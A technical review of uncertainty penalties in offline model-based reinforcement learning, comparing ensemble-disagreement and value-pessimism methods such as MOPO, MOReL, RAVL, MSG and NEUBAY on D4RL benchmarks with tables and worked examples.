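Researchers used ensembles of dynamics models to limit exploitation before anyone subtracted ensemble disagreement from the reward. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) found that a policy trained in one learned model tends to exploit regions where that model has little data, so they trained the policy on experience from several models instead. The same year, Chua and colleagues introduced a planner that simulated each candidate plan under different ensemble members. Both methods worked online, so new data could correct model errors the ensemble didn't catch.

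Janner and colleagues' MBPO (model-based policy optimization, 2019) also simulates experience with an ensemble, and a randomly chosen member predicts each step. If a policy exploits one member's error, other members that don't share the error soon make the predictions, so the policy gains less from it. Yu and colleagues ran MBPO offline and measured the ensemble's effect by itself. On one dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, MBPO's return was about 5,600 with an ensemble and about 2,250 with a single model. Judging the penalty therefore requires comparing it with an ensemble that has no penalty, since the ensemble already dilutes individual errors.

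### The first comparisons, from 2020

Yu and colleagues tested their method, MOPO, on twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. The datasets cover three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. For each robot, the "random" data come from an untrained policy and the "medium" data from a partly trained one. The "mixed" data contain all the data collected while training a policy to a set level of performance. The "medium-expert" data combine a million steps from a fully trained policy with a million from a weaker one.

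A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The table gives averages over six training runs. MBPO is the method without a penalty, and imitation copies the recorded actions.

| Data | Robot | No penalty (MBPO) | Penalty (MOPO) | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | HalfCheetah | 30.7 | 35.4 | 2.1 |
| Random | Hopper | 4.5 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| Random | Walker2d | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
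| Medium | HalfCheetah | 28.3 | 42.3 | 36.1 |
| Medium | Hopper | 4.9 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 12.7 | 17.8 | 6.6 |
| Mixed | HalfCheetah | 47.3 | 53.1 | 38.4 |
| Mixed | Hopper | 49.8 | 67.5 | 11.8 |
| Mixed | Walker2d | 22.2 | 39.0 | 11.3 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 9.7 | 63.3 | 35.8 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 56.0 | 23.7 | 111.9 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 7.6 | 44.6 | 6.4 |

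The penalized method scores higher on eleven of the twelve datasets and averages 36.7, against 23.5 without the penalty. Imitating the data averages 25.1, slightly better than training in a learned model without the penalty. The penalty helps most on HalfCheetah medium-expert, where it raises the score from 9.7 to 63.3.

The exception is Hopper medium-expert, where the score falls from 56.0 to 23.7 with the penalty, although half of the data come from an expert and imitation reaches 111.9. Scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 38.0 for MOPO on HalfCheetah medium-expert and 34.5 for MBPO on Hopper medium-expert. On two datasets, the methods used simulated runs of different lengths as well as different rewards, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

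Yu and colleagues also built two tasks in which a good policy has to go beyond the recorded data. For the first, they took the experience of Ant, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead, and recomputed the rewards to favour running at a 30-degree angle. MOPO scored 2,531 and MBPO only 14, while the best recorded run scored 2,312 under the new reward. For the second, they rewarded a running HalfCheetah for jumping. MOPO scored 4,017 and MBPO 2,971, both well above the best recorded run at 1,809.

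These two tasks test less directly whether the penalty stops a policy from steering simulated runs towards errors that raise its predicted reward. The runs used random actions instead of the policy's own, because random actions worked better, so the policy learned from the runs but did not control where they went.

The gains also stopped when the new task moved too far from the data. At an angle of 45 degrees, MOPO scored 2,571, somewhat below the best recorded run. At 60 degrees it scored 841, about the average of the recorded runs, and at 90 degrees it scored −503. A penalty can discourage a policy from relying on bad predictions, but it doesn't make those predictions more accurate.

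### Was it disagreement that helped?

MOPO's penalty is the largest noise variance that any ensemble member predicts, so its benchmark scores are not evidence about disagreement. Yu and colleagues tested disagreement in an appendix, where they changed only the penalty. They measured disagreement as the largest distance between one member's predicted mean and the ensemble average. They also tried the model's true error as a penalty on the two tasks where they could compute it. The figures are raw returns, with standard deviations across six runs.

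| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed | Walker2d, mixed | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Learned variance | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

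Ensemble disagreement and learned variance work about equally well as penalties on the two benchmark datasets, but learned variance does better on the two tasks that require the policy to go beyond the data. On those harder tasks, either penalty does far better than none. On HalfCheetah mixed, each changes the average return by less than 1%, although both reduce the variation between runs. The penalty seems to matter most when the policy has to act where the model has little training data.

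Yu and colleagues also used the true error as the penalty, as an upper bound on what a better uncertainty estimate could achieve. On HalfCheetah mixed, its return is about 9% higher than the learned variance's, so a better estimate could help there. On the jumping task, its return is slightly lower, so it isn't really an upper bound. One reason may be that an error in the next state matters only if it changes that state's value, as the telescoping lemma shows.

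The table also gives some reason to doubt that MBPO is a good stand-in for "no penalty". Yu and colleagues describe MBPO as essentially their method without the penalty, but it scored 2,971 on the jumping task, while MOPO with its penalty removed scored −981. The standard deviation across runs was 5,625, so the gap could be due to chance or to differences in implementation.

Kidambi and colleagues used disagreement itself in MOReL, ending a simulated run when disagreement exceeds a threshold. They report the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of environment and dataset, against 5 for the best earlier algorithm. On the twelve D4RL combinations in the first table, MOReL's scores average 64.4, compared with 36.7 for MOPO. On Hopper medium-expert, MOReL scored 108.7.

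MOReL's lead over MOPO is hard to credit to disagreement or to the hard cut-off. Lu and colleagues point out that MOReL's D4RL scores come from a newer version of the datasets, with better recorded runs for Hopper, and that MOReL trains its policy with a different algorithm. They also found that the published code lacks the absorbing HALT state described in the paper, uses a halting penalty of a different size, and hard-codes the reward function, which the paper describes as learned. They conclude that MOReL may have beaten MOPO either because of its pessimism or despite it.

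### Replaying the exploits in the real simulator

Final scores mix the quality of the penalty with everything else in an algorithm. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the penalties directly with the error they are supposed to track. They computed six penalties from the same ensembles:

- the largest learned variance of any member, as in MOPO
- the largest difference between two members' predicted means, as in MOReL
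- the ensemble standard deviation, which combines disagreement with predicted noise
- the ensemble variance, which is the square of the standard deviation
- the variance of log-likelihoods: draw a next state from one member, compute how likely each member considers it, and take the variance of the logarithms
- the leave-one-out KL divergence, between one member's predicted distribution and the combined prediction of the others

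They measured the error as the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states, which suits these simulators because their dynamics are deterministic.

In their first test, a conventional one, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and evaluated it on others that different policies had recorded for the same robot. This checks the penalties on unfamiliar data, but not on data selected because the ensemble predicts it wrongly.

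The second test uses data that a policy selected. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the learned model with no penalty, from four random starts, and kept the five whose returns the model most overestimated compared with what they earned in the real simulator. They ran these policies in the model, recorded the penalty at every step, and loaded each imagined state and action into the real simulator to see what would have happened next.

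The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error in both tests. It is 1 if the penalty sorts the transitions exactly by their error and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
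| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest learned variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Four of the six penalties track the error reasonably well, and the ensemble standard deviation is the best or joint best in every column. The last two are nearly useless for HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues suspect that likelihoods are too sensitive to errors in the predicted noise, and they note that the KL penalty came from an online method that works with much less data.

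On Hopper, the ensemble standard deviation ranks the errors that a policy exploits as well as it ranks other errors. On HalfCheetah, its correlation with the errors falls from 0.82 to 0.61 when a policy exploits them, and the correlations for the other useful penalties fall by a similar amount. A check on held-out data would not have revealed this drop. Two robots are too few to show which result is typical.

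### What a correlation of 0.6 leaves uncaught

A rank correlation of 0.61 between penalty and error would be respectable for many purposes, but it still leaves some of the model's worst errors with low penalties. If the two follow a joint normal distribution after each is suitably rescaled, about 9% of the worst tenth of errors carry a penalty below the median, compared with about 1% at a correlation of 0.82.

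A policy that moved through the model at random would rarely benefit from those low-penalty errors, but an optimizer needs only a few that raise its return, and it can revisit them repeatedly. If the model contains 25 independent errors of this size, the chance that at least one has a below-median penalty is about 20% at a correlation of 0.82 and about 90% at 0.61. Many such errors would not help the policy, because they lower the predicted return or leave it unchanged. The calculation shows only that when the penalty misses a moderate share of errors, a search through relatively few of them can be almost certain to find one it missed.

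The replay test probably also overstates how well the penalties work. Lu and colleagues trained their exploiting policies without a penalty, so training did not steer those policies toward errors on which the ensemble members agree. Training on the penalized reward does, so the errors a policy then exploits will disproportionately be ones the penalty misses. Measuring this effect would require repeating the replay with policies trained under the penalty, which neither test did.

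The size of the penalty matters as well as its ranking, because training subtracts the penalty itself. The linear correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and the error on exploiting policies is only 0.52 for HalfCheetah and 0.55 for Hopper.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well each penalty detects rare, large errors. They counted a transition's error as large if it exceeded the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile, and pooled the results for both robots. At the 99th percentile, the ensemble standard deviation is higher for a transition with a large error than for an ordinary one 93% of the time. Its average precision is 0.25, meaning that about a quarter of flagged transitions have large errors, averaged over possible thresholds. Chance would give 0.01, so the penalty is informative. But a designer who sets the threshold low enough to catch most of the large errors will also penalize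 many accurate predictions.

### Far from the data, but correct

To test whether an ensemble works by keeping the policy close to the recorded data, Lu and colleagues measured how far each imagined state and action lay from the nearest recorded one. The ensemble standard deviation detects large prediction errors better than large distances. It ranks a transition in the top tenth for error above an ordinary one 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a transition in the top tenth for distance.

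Distance from the training data can be a poor guide to a model's error. In one imagined Hopper run, Lu and colleagues found a stretch where the states closely resembled the training data but the model predicted the next state badly, and another where the predictions were accurate although nothing similar was in the data. A penalty based on distance would be too small in the first stretch and too large in the second.

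This mostly supports using disagreement as a penalty. If the model has learned a regularity that still holds far from the data, a policy can use it, as the angled Ant did. Lu and colleagues suggest that these methods may succeed because of such transitions, which are new but accurate. They also mention a less favorable explanation for high certainty far from the data, called feature collapse, in which a network maps distant inputs to nearly the same internal representation as familiar ones. Disagreement among the members then cannot reveal that the input is new.

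### How much depends on the settings

MOPO's poor result on Hopper medium-expert depended on its settings. Lu and colleagues first reproduced the result, scoring 24.9, then ran an automatic search over the type of penalty, its weight, the length of the simulated runs and the number of models. The settings selected for this dataset kept MOPO's own penalty, the largest learned variance, but raised its weight from the 1 used by Yu and colleagues to about 39 and lengthened the runs from 5 steps to 43. The score rose to 105.8, still slightly below the 111.9 achieved by imitation. Because several settings changed at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the heavier penalty.

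The search raised the average score over the twelve datasets from 34.2 for their reproduction of MOPO to 65.2, and the improvement was statistically significant on nine of them. It chose the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine datasets, the largest learned variance on three, and the largest pairwise difference on none. The chosen weights ranged from 0.21 to 39 and the run lengths from 5 to 47 steps.

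Long simulated runs were distrusted because errors can compound, and across 30,000 runs the median error does grow with the number of steps. But Lu and colleagues found that errors within a single run tend to come in spikes, after which the run often returns to states where the model is accurate. A longer run has more spikes, so it needs a penalty that catches them, but it also gives the policy more experience of the consequences of its own actions. The spikes also support Yu and colleagues' argument for using a penalty instead of a cut-off, since ending the run at the first spike discards the accurate steps after it.

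The best number of models is less clear. MOPO trains seven models, simulates with the best five and computes its penalty from all seven, while MOReL uses four for both. Lu and colleagues found that adding models improved the penalty's correlation with error in some settings and worsened it in others, depending on the robot, the data and the penalty. Penalties that take a maximum over the models also tend to grow as models are added, so a weight tuned for five models is wrong for ten. The ensemble standard deviation changes much less as models are added.

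The shape of a penalty also matters. On Hopper, the ensemble standard deviation did well in the search but the variance never did, although the two rank errors almost equally well. On HalfCheetah, the variance did better. Squaring barely changes the order of the penalties, but it makes large ones much larger relative to small ones. Rank correlation with the errors is therefore not enough to predict which penalty will produce the better policy.

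A designer with only a fixed dataset couldn't run such a search, so the results Lu and colleagues got without tuning for each dataset are more relevant. They fixed the run length at 20 steps, used the ensemble standard deviation, and let training adjust the penalty weight automatically to meet one target value. This single recipe averaged 49.0, 43% above MOPO, which Yu and colleagues had tuned for each dataset. Choosing the better of two such recipes for each dataset raised the average to 57.8.

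The gains carried over only partly to harder tasks. Lu and colleagues also tested tasks in which a simulated hand handles a pen or a hammer and rewards are rare. Tuning raised the score on the expert pen data from 15.1 to 50.6, but CQL, a method that learns cautious value estimates without a dynamics model, reached 107.0. Lu and colleagues suspect that the learned model predicts rare rewards poorly.

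### Benchmarks and designs in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still use an ensemble but increasingly measure its spread in quantities other than the next state. Fang and colleagues' method combines a penalty on the spread in estimated future return with a cut-off for implausible states. In their February 2026 comparison on the twelve D4RL combinations, it averages 80.8. MOBILE, a 2023 method by Sun and colleagues that also penalizes spread in value estimates, averages 80.0, and MOPO averages 70.3.

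MOPO's average in that comparison is nearly twice its original 36.7. Fang and colleagues write that they took the scores from the published papers, but MOPO's can't have come from its 2020 paper. The figures most likely come from a later rerun with new settings and newer datasets. If so, better tuning and better data account for much of the apparent progress since 2020, and the change of penalty accounts for around ten points at most. The lead of 0.8 over MOBILE is too small to support any conclusion, particularly since Fang and colleagues tuned the penalty weight and the cut-off separately for each dataset. Their preprint is also unfinished, with a blank in the conclusion where the size of the improvement should be.

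Their ablation is more informative than their ranking, because it changes one component at a time. It covers the medium dataset for each robot.

| Robot | Full method | No cut-off | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Removing the penalty lowers the score by between 22 and 38 points, several times more than removing the cut-off does. So penalizing ensemble spread still helps a lot in a recent system with a more elaborate dynamics model. Fang and colleagues also report a linear correlation of 0.79 between their plausibility score and the model's error. But they measured it on recorded transitions, some with added noise, not on transitions that a policy found by exploiting the model. The replay test on HalfCheetah is a reason to expect a lower correlation on exploited transitions.

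Disagreement has also been used beyond single-agent control. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use it to find strategies for a two-player bargaining game from a fixed set of recorded games. Their ensemble predicts how the game unfolds, and the penalty is the largest difference between two members' predicted rewards. They first tried differences in predicted transitions, which gave weaker results. They judge a solution by its regret, the most a player could gain by switching strategies, so lower is better.

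In their experiments, average disagreement rose with the error in the predicted payoffs, and heavier penalties led to strategies whose payoffs the model predicted more accurately. But the heaviest penalties did not give the best strategies. In one configuration, regret was 2.26 at a penalty weight of 2, 2.12 at a weight of 4 and 3.75 at a weight of 6. At the highest weight, the method avoided good but uncertain strategies.

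The benefit also depended on the data. With 2,000 recorded games between players who moved at random, the penalized method reached a regret of 1.66, compared with 2.24 for the same method without the penalty. With only 500 such games, its regret was 4.23, and a simpler method that mixes its solution with imitation of the recorded players did at least as well, at 3.85. Nguyen and Wellman's explanation is that so few random games give the ensemble little basis for telling which strategies are uncertain.

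## Is disagreement between dynamics models the right thing to penalize?

Penalizing disagreement between dynamics models often improves the policy. On the standard benchmarks, much of the damage this prevents comes from faulty estimates of future return, which the penalty was not designed to address. These faults appear even when the dynamics are perfect. Some researchers have since tried penalizing disagreement about the return estimates. Others have dropped the penalty and trained policies to do well on average across the ensemble.

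### Values that training never corrects

Most of these methods train a value function $Q(s,a)$, a network that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Each update moves the estimate towards a target,

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Using one estimate to train another like this is known as bootstrapping. It works if the estimate at $s'$ also receives updates of its own.

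Short simulated runs break this condition. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge-of-reach state as one that a run can reach at its last step but, under any policy, no earlier. For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered cells, by at most one cell per action. The dataset covers cells 0 to 10, and each run starts in one of those cells and lasts five steps. A run can reach cell 15 only at its last step, so the value of cell 15 is used to update the value of cell 14 but is never updated itself. If the network puts the value of cell 15 at 1,000 when the truth is 50, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the estimate for cell 14 rises to about 990. The policy then steers the robot toward cell 15, and no simulated experience corrects the estimate. A five-step run passes about 95% of the error at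 its last state back to its first.

The failure in this example does not depend on model error, so Sims and colleagues tested whether it would occur without any. They replaced the learned dynamics with the real simulator and kept the rest of the procedure, including the short runs. Every penalty on dynamics uncertainty is then zero, which makes MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE the same algorithm. The table also includes their own method, RAVL, which applies pessimism to values instead of dynamics.

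| Data | Robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | HalfCheetah | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Mixed | Hopper | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Mixed | Walker2d | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With perfect dynamics, MOBILE's scores collapsed on Walker2d and on Hopper medium-expert, though they should have risen if model error were the only problem. The same happened on the medium datasets, where Hopper fell from 106.6 to 17.2 and Walker2d from 87.7 to 7.2. HalfCheetah scores fell much less.

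Other evidence points to the value function too. When Sims and colleagues trained an agent on Walker2d medium-expert with learned dynamics and no penalty, its value estimates grew beyond $10^{10}$. Rewards would have to be around $10^8$ per step to justify such values, but the model's rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards. In a two-dimensional toy world with known dynamics, the same procedure failed until they inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states. The corrected states made up only 0.4% of those used in training.

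Dynamics penalties may have worked because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where dynamics models also disagree more. A policy that avoids disagreement then also avoids many untrained values. Sims and colleagues measured the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of a value ensemble as 0.49 on Hopper mixed, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. The dynamics penalty is therefore only a rough substitute for one aimed at untrained values.

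But the test doesn't show that model errors are harmless. Sims and colleagues point out that learned dynamics are very accurate on these benchmarks and treat model error as a separate problem that may matter more elsewhere. In their experiments with camera images, keeping a dynamics penalty alongside value pessimism improved the results. Model error probably mattered on HalfCheetah too. On the medium-expert data, the unpenalized method scored 84.9 with true dynamics, while Yu and colleagues' unpenalized policy scored 9.7 with learned dynamics. The two results come from different code and different versions of the data, however.

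A designer with perfect dynamics could also simulate longer runs, which would leave fewer states at the edge of reach. The practical danger is improving the dynamics model while keeping the runs short. On Walker2d medium-expert, MOPO failed as Sims and colleagues moved the learned model towards the true one, even though they retuned the penalty weight, trying values up to 200.

### Penalizing disagreement about value

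RAVL trains several value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate in the target. With learned dynamics and no dynamics penalty, it averages 77.3 over the twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. Measuring disagreement between value functions is also consistent with the telescoping lemma, because errors in the predicted next state that leave the return unchanged need not make the value functions disagree.

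The technique comes from methods that have no dynamics model at all. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained $N$ value functions on the recorded transitions and used their minimum both in the target and as the score that the policy maximizes. If the members' estimates for an action behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

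$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j Q_j\big]\;\approx\; m-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\pi$ here is the number. The minimum is therefore a penalty on disagreement whose weight depends on the number of members. The weight is about 1.5 for ten members and about 3.0 for 500.

With the extra members, the method averaged 84.5 over 18 datasets, compared with 16.2 for the standard version with two value functions and 73.7 for CQL. But Hopper needed 200 to 500 members. An and colleagues traced this to members whose estimates all rise for nearly the same change in the action.

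A small example shows why similar slopes are a problem. Suppose two members agree on a recorded action, and their estimates rise equally steeply, by 1 per unit of movement, in directions 20 degrees apart. Moving one unit halfway between these directions raises both estimates by 0.98 and creates no disagreement. Moving one unit at right angles to that raises one estimate by 0.17 and lowers the other by the same amount. A policy that follows the steepest rise in the average estimate takes the halfway direction, so its movement adds no disagreement to penalize.

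An and colleagues added a training term that penalizes the cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of ensemble members. The average score stayed about the same, at 85.2, but Hopper now needed fewer than 50 members. The term helped more on a task in which a simulated hand learns to turn a pen from only 25 human demonstrations, raising the score from 9.5 to 52.1.

Combining value pessimism with a dynamics model can give the policy more freedom. Without the model, ensemble members disagree about actions unlike those in the dataset, so the penalty keeps the policy near recorded behaviour. A dynamics model lets the policy try new actions in simulation, and the penalty then falls mainly on states at the edge of reach. RAVL scored 78.7 on HalfCheetah medium, compared with 65.9 for An and colleagues' method, but on Hopper medium RAVL scored 90.6 and their method 101.6.

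### How shared targets distort the spread

In both RAVL and An and colleagues' method, all members train towards the same target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that this common design can turn a penalty into a bonus. They compare two targets, where $\bar Q$ and $s_Q$ are the ensemble's mean and standard deviation:

$$\text{independent: } y_i=r+\gamma Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big),\qquad \text{shared: } y=r+\gamma\big(\bar Q-s_Q\big)\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

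When each ensemble member trains on its own target, a member that overrates a distant state also overrates the states leading to it, so the spread between members at the start reflects uncertainty about the whole path. A shared target removes these differences at every update and subtracts the current spread instead.

The deductions can go wrong because a network's estimates are linked, and lowering one estimate can raise another. Ghasemipour and colleagues work this out for infinitely wide networks. Let $D_i$ be a vector of the deviations in member $i$'s estimates that come from its random starting weights, and let $B$ be the matrix that carries values back along the recorded transitions. Once training has settled, the penalties are

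$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(BD_i)^2\big]},\qquad \text{shared: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_i^2\big]},$$

with squares and roots applied to each entry separately.

Suppose the row of $B$ for one state-action pair has a weight of 1 on the pair itself and −0.5 on another pair, and the deviations at these pairs have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The shared penalty is $1\times1-0.5\times3=-0.5$, which raises the value by 0.5. If the two deviations are uncorrelated, the independent penalty is $\sqrt{1^2+(0.5\times3)^2}\approx1.8$. The independent penalty cannot be negative because it is a standard deviation of the final estimates.

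Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 random problems with linear value functions and discarded those in which the estimates could diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs (at least 22%), the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one state-action pair. But each problem had only 25 recorded transitions in 60 dimensions, which makes strange extrapolation more likely, so the rate may be much lower on real datasets.

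The choice of target mattered most in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and gets a reward only near the goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, MSG, uses independent targets and trains the policy on the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With 64 ensemble members, it scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two datasets for the largest maze, while the best earlier method they tested scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets differed from MSG by only two lines of code, but they failed completely on the harder mazes with either 4 or 64 members.

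Shared targets did less harm on the running robots. The shared minimum did as well as independent targets with four members, but with 64 its performance dropped markedly on 7 of 12 datasets. Yet An and colleagues got excellent scores from a shared minimum over hundreds of members, so the harm from sharing seems to depend on the task and the tuning. In a large maze, the value of one reward has to travel back through a long chain of updates, so the distortion may build up more.

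A value ensemble with independent targets isn't enough on every dataset. Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes had to add a term, similar to CQL's, that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. It helped when the data were narrow, such as recordings of only an expert, and when small deviations had large consequences, as on Hopper and Walker2d. They suggest that an ensemble trained without bad actions can't predict how bad they are.

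### The ensemble as a set of possible worlds

A more radical proposal keeps the dynamics ensemble but drops the penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* introduces NEUBAY, an algorithm that treats 100 dynamics models as equally likely candidates for the real environment. The policy maximizes its average return over these models. NEUBAY uses one model for the whole of each simulated run, whereas MBPO switches models at random between steps. The policy also has a memory, so it can learn to recognize which model it is running in and adapt.

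The paper illustrates the benefit with a choice between two slot machines. The dataset contains only plays of the first machine, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. The ensemble's members disagree about ten times as much on the second machine, so a policy with a large enough penalty always plays the first.

Suppose the second machine pays either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and ten plays are enough to tell which. Over 100 plays, the penalized policy earns 50 on average. A policy that tries the second machine ten times and then picks the better one earns 47 if the second machine pays 20% of the time and 80 if it pays 80%, an average of 63.5. The trial loses little because the policy can go back to the first machine. If one play of the second machine could destroy the robot, the average could be much lower.

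Removing the penalty brings back the overestimated values, which NEUBAY counters with long simulated runs. Over a run of $H$ steps, the updates together give the first state the target

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_j+\gamma^H\,Q(\text{last state}).$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the last estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. As the number of steps grows, the target relies more on simulated rewards, which are useful only if the dynamics model stays accurate for that long.

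NEUBAY therefore still needs ensemble disagreement, but only to end a run when it exceeds the largest value found in the dataset. MOReL also stops at a threshold, but adds a large negative reward, while NEUBAY uses the value function to estimate the rewards that would have followed. NEUBAY also applies layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each dynamics network. Without it, predicted states on HalfCheetah medium-expert began to grow uncontrollably after about ten steps.

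In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of simulated runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Lowering the stopping threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset shortened the simulated runs and cut the average score on the D4RL running tasks from 80.1 to 22.5. Value estimates were far too high in the failed training runs. This supports Sims and colleagues' diagnosis in a setting with learned dynamics, where a perfect model can't explain the failure.

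The table compares NEUBAY with the best conservative method that uses a dynamics model. NeoRL is a second benchmark with the same running robots. The policies that produced its data vary their actions less, so the data covers fewer situations. Adroit contains the tasks with the simulated hand.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running tasks | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
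| NeoRL running tasks | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY trails on all four averages, but its results depend strongly on the data. It is among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. It scored 34.1 on Walker2d random, where the previous best was 27.9, but 54.2 on Hopper medium, where the best method scored 110.8. It set a new highest average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

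The slot-machine argument explains only part of this. A version of NEUBAY without memory can't adapt to what it saw earlier in an episode, yet it averaged 75.8 on the D4RL running tasks and 66.8 on NeoRL, where it beat the full version. In AntMaze, however, removing memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero.

### Pessimism that varies with the state

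A designer can also choose something between the average world and the worst one. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, maintain a belief over dynamics models and shift it towards the unfavourable ones separately at each state and action. Their method, PhyB, computes the value $q_i$ of the next state under each model $i$, keeps the $k$ lowest and averages them with weights

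$$\alpha_i\;\propto\;e^{-q_i/\nu}.$$

A small $\nu$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest value, while a large one weights the $k$ models almost equally.

With $k=3$ and $\nu=5$, PhyB leaves the estimate at 10 if five models all predict a value of 10. If they predict 4, 9, 10, 11 and 16, the plain average is still 10, but PhyB gives 6.2. The deduction depends on how much the models disagree about the value.

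Lin and colleagues' lower bound on the true return assumes that the true dynamics are among the ensemble's models. This rules out an error that all the models share, much as admissibility does in Yu and colleagues' theorem. Even under this assumption, PhyB can overestimate the return. If the model that predicts 4 is correct, an estimate of 6.2 is 2.2 too high. Lin and colleagues call their objective a strict lower bound when the assumption holds, but their inequality allows an overestimate of up to $\nu\gamma\log k/(1-\gamma)$. This allowance disappears only when $k=1$ or as $\nu$ goes to zero, and both bring back the worst case at every step.

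They report state-of-the-art results on D4RL with fixed settings. If that holds up on new tasks, it would address a weakness of most methods in this field, including NEUBAY, which was tuned separately for each dataset by checking the finished policy in the real environment.

### When a penalty discards useful behaviour

The NEUBAY experiments include a test that adds the penalty to the reward and leaves the other settings unchanged. The penalty is the ensemble's disagreement divided by its average over the dataset, which makes the weight $\lambda$ comparable across tasks. The AntMaze column covers the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero.

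| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | D4RL running tasks | NeoRL running tasks | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

On the D4RL running tasks, a light penalty hardly changes the average score, but the average hides large effects on single datasets. With the best penalty weight for each dataset, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper medium and from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper random. Heavy penalties made the results significantly worse on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets.

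A penalty is more useful when the recorded behaviour is good but narrow, because staying near that behaviour already gives a decent return and the dynamics models have little evidence about anything else. Hopper medium is an example. But narrow data do not guarantee that a penalty will help. Results on HalfCheetah medium stayed below those of the best competing methods at every penalty weight, and the AntMaze data are narrow too.

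A penalty can be especially harmful when rewards are rare. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 200 steps is worth 0.13 at the start, while a penalty of 0.002 on each of those steps adds up to 0.17 after discounting. If the policy can avoid the penalty by standing still, it gets a higher return by doing so than by pursuing the reward. The penalty then rules out the only behaviour that could succeed, even if the dynamics model predicts all 200 steps correctly.

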